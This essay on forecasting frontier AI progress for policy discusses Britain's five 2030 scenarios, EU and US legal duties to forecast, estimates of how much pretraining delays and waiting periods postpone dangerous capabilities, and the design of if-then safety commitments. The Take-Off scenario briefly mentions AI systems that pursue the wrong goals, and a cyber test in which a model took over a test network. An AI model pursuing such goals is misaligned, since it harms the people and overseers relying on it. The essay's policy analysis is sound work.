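For security, the reviewers favor assuming the earlier of the plausible dates. Cyber forecasting during 2026 supports this, because AISI repeatedly expected less progress than occurred. In other areas, they prefer measures that would work reasonably well on several timelines to measures that depend on one.

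They also suggest triggers, observable results that should make a government reassess its plans. One is an AI system that completes several-week software projects without help. Another is AI automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test for the first, but only the developers have good data on the second. Each developer may be reluctant to be the first to publish its figures, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic suggest.

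RAND's reviewers advise against tripwires that trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated tests that were supposed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a result means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could foresee. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, by contrast, proposes that stricter access controls, independent review or suspension should "activate automatically" when certain capabilities or incidents appear, with a general review every three or six months.

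The two proposals mostly concern decisions of different scale, so they conflict less than they appear to. A tax office can automatically suspend an AI tool after a serious error and restore it the next week if the alarm was false. A mistaken national ban on a model would do far more harm, so ministers will want to look at the evidence first. But if a trigger only requires a meeting, no action may follow. Governments could at least set in advance who must decide, by when, and what happens if they don't.

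### Britain's five scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026), released in June, describes five futures that British government departments can use to test their plans.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of mental tasks | Few organisations adopt AI, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Better than humans at a minority of mental tasks | Adoption is wide, many people lose their jobs, and security measures struggle |
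| Augmented Growth | Equal to most humans at most mental tasks | People stay involved in most work, new jobs appear and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Equal to most humans at most mental tasks | AI replaces many workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | The economy grows strongly, but companies race and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals pose severe risks |

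The office built its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would be and who would have access to it, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team removed those that did not make sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the new set, the office separated job losses from adoption, making six uncertainties, and rewrote the evidence.

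Departments are supposed to take a policy and ask how it would perform in each scenario. They can also use the scenarios to plan for contingencies and look for early warnings. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that a department can add its own policy and see what changes. They are deliberately general, and the office encourages each department to work out the details for its own field.

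A health department might test a plan that relies on AI companies to block criminals' requests against the five scenarios. The plan could work in Slow Burn or Augmented Growth, but it would probably fail in Open Frontier, where criminals can download capable models. Paying for hospital security staff at night would help in all five. The department learns which plan is more robust without having to agree on a forecast.

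The office gives no probabilities, which makes the scenarios easier for departments to share but harder to use for decisions about money. A planner without probabilities might choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between a choice's outcome and the best available outcome. In the safeguard example, starting now causes a regret of at most 10, if the early start proves unnecessary. Waiting can cause a regret of 90, because the ministry loses 100 to save 10. The rule therefore favours starting now, but it would do so just as strongly if the chance of the threat were one in a million. Once a department has found a plan's weaknesses, it still needs at least a rough probability to decide which ones are worth fixing.

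The scenarios also describe the world in 2030, whereas a safeguard's budget depends on what happens before then. Departments could therefore ask which results in 2027 would suggest that the world was heading for Take-Off rather than Augmented Growth. They would have to repeat the exercise often. The office published its 2023 scenarios only in April 2025, and the new edition gives METR's time horizon as 12 hours, although METR had measured at least 16 hours by the time the edition appeared.

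### Legal duties to forecast

Some rules now require forecasts. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on the most advanced models requires each company to define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards for each tier. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

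This relies on developers, who have the best information because they know what they plan to train and when. It also connects the date to a decision. A company that expects to reach the next tier in nine months but needs 12 months to prepare the safeguards for it can see that it is already three months late. But the company also chooses its own tiers, within limits, and has reasons to report a date later or earlier than it expects, since a late date reduces pressure from regulators and an early one may impress investors. The EU's AI Office could discourage such misreporting by comparing past estimates with what happened and publishing the results.

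In the United States, Congress gave a similar task to the military. Section 1535 of the defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that the committee would study the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI. Lawfare reports that its members are senior defence officials. The summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* lists their duties as developing policies for adopting AI, assessing where the technology is heading, and analysing its risks and adversaries' progress. They must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

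In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count the committee among the most notable of the act's nearly two dozen AI provisions. Unlike a company that signs the EU code, the committee has to consider the whole field, including foreign developers whose plans it cannot inspect. Its members can also change the Pentagon's plans, which outside forecasters cannot do.

However, the schedule is slow relative to AI progress. The act became law on 18 December 2025, more than 13 months before the report is due. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about tenfold in that time and about 70 per cent between quarterly meetings. RAND's reviewers warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. The committee could keep its quarterly meetings for large decisions, and have staff check a few indicators every week and give them the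 authority to call a meeting early.

### How much time a delay buys

Governments and companies can also try to change the date. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which he gave better security for the model's weights and better alignment as the main reasons. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

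A day later, the AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). It estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length, though Lifland thought the group's model slightly understated the effect. The delay applies to one pretraining run, while the company's other research continues.

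The group and others have made similar estimates for larger measures. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
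| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | Automation of nearly all office work | Lifland |
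| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Cap of 15% on computing power for research into new capabilities | About a year | A runaway acceleration of AI research | Larsen and Dean |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that waiting periods achieve so little because a company that cannot yet use its newest model for research keeps using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. The cap on computing power has a larger estimated effect because it limits research directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, call their figure a rough estimate and assume the cap begins in January 2027.

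Officials can use these conditional forecasts of a policy's effect to value a delay. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the ministry starts building now and the threat has about a 3.3 per cent chance of arriving in each of the first 18 months. A delay helps if it pushes the threat's arrival past month 12, when the safeguard is ready. A delay of two to three days reduces the expected loss by about 0.3, a two-month delay by 6.7, and a one-year delay by 40.

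The estimate can never be checked directly, because nobody can observe a world in which Anthropic started training in November. Lifland's figures for the waiting periods are medians of wide distributions, and they generously assume that the rule applies to every small improvement in a model. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown, agreed with China, and low estimates for modest measures support its case. But Lifland calls even the 14-day period "non-negligible", which suggests that he is not dismissing everything short of a pause.

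The estimate also measures only one benefit of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its next model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have been between training runs anyway. Outsiders could judge this better if Anthropic published which security and alignment measures it had completed by January.

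### The case for resilience

Some critics think governments should rely much less on such numbers. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a credible probability needs either a record of similar events, as insurers have for car accidents, or a well-tested theory, as astronomers have for asteroid impacts. Forecasters have neither for human extinction caused by AI, so they can offer only their judgement, and nobody can check how good that judgement is for events so rare.

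*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) recommends resilience, meaning improving society's ability to prevent and absorb harm whatever form it takes. Its suggestions include reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders use AI. It favors this approach over restricting powerful AI to a few companies, which it argues would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

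The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament supports part of this argument, since short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term views to trust. But an imprecise forecast can still settle a decision. In the safeguard example, starting now is worthwhile at any chance above 10 per cent. If credible forecasts range from 15 to 40 per cent, the ministry should start, and it does not need to know which forecast is right. If a precaution costs 100 and would prevent a loss of 10,000, the break-even chance is 1 per cent. Forecasts that range from 0.1 to 10 per cent fall on both sides of that threshold, so they cannot settle the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in cases like the second, where the event is unprecedented and the precaution is expensive. It is much weaker for forecasts of whether open-weight models will match a known cyber result within a year.

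Building resilience also takes time. A country cannot train thousands of security staff, replace old hospital machines or reform unemployment insurance in the week after an attack. Nor can it do everything at once, so it has to choose, for example, whether to repair software or improve ventilation in public buildings first. That choice depends partly on whether the cyber threat or the biological one will come first. A government that makes no forecast is likely to follow its existing budget, and so to plan as if next year will resemble this one.

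Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that powerful technologies spread slowly through the economy, so governments will have time to see most problems developing and respond. That is plausible for jobs in hospitals or courts, where employers have to reorganise work and satisfy regulators. It is less reassuring for cyberattacks, because attackers can adopt a new model without anyone's permission. RAND's reviewers, who cite the pair on real-world barriers to misuse, value forecasts mainly for reducing surprise. On this view, a government should build resilience first and use forecasts to decide what to build, in what order and by when.

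### Commitments that wait for a test

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular step if a test gives a particular result. For example, a company might promise that if its model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it will not release the model until it has stronger safeguards. People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still make the same promise, since those who think it is decades away don't expect to have to act on the promise soon. Leading AI companies' safety frameworks largely work this way.

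The test has to give enough warning for the promised step. The longest warning that could be necessary is

W = interval between tests + time to run and analyse a test + lead time of the safeguard.

If a company tests every three months, needs a month to analyse the results and takes 12 months to build the safeguard, W is 16 months. The trigger therefore has to be a weaker ability that appears at least 16 months before the dangerous one.

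To place the trigger, the company must forecast the rate of progress. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow nearly fivefold in 16 months, so the company should start building the safeguard at about 33 hours. If they double every four months, they grow sixteenfold, and it should start at 10 hours. If the company sets its trigger at 33 hours and progress follows the faster rate, it will have only about nine months before the model becomes dangerous. In the worst case, where the safeguard takes 16 months to build, it will be about seven months late.

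Capabilities can also go from well below a trigger to well above it between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over AISI's Zero Energy network, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every attempt. A commitment to act once a model succeeded in, for example, one attempt out of five would have given no warning. Testing unfinished models more often would help, as would harder tests that record partial progress.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a related objection to a stricter scheme, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development until it has answered their concerns. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A driver who knows exactly where the edge is may still find that the brakes are weaker than expected. Westover adds that nobody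 yet knows how to show that a highly capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them to approve the model.

Under either scheme, a late result leaves time only for measures that work almost immediately. A developer can withhold a model, restrict it to approved customers or stop using it for research, and a government can order any of these steps. But, as the directive on Fable 5 showed, officials without a settled procedure may cut off every customer. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects policymakers to try to slow AI at some point and warns that they will choose a flawed mechanism unless someone has worked out a better one beforehand. Even a well-designed emergency order would do little about an open-weight model.

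A commitment can include a date in case tests detect a capability late. A company might promise to begin building a safeguard when a model reaches a time horizon of 10 hours or on 1 July 2027, whichever comes first. If the tests miss the capability, work still starts in July. The company could postpone the date only by publishing evidence that the danger was further away than it had thought, so uncertainty alone would not justify a delay.
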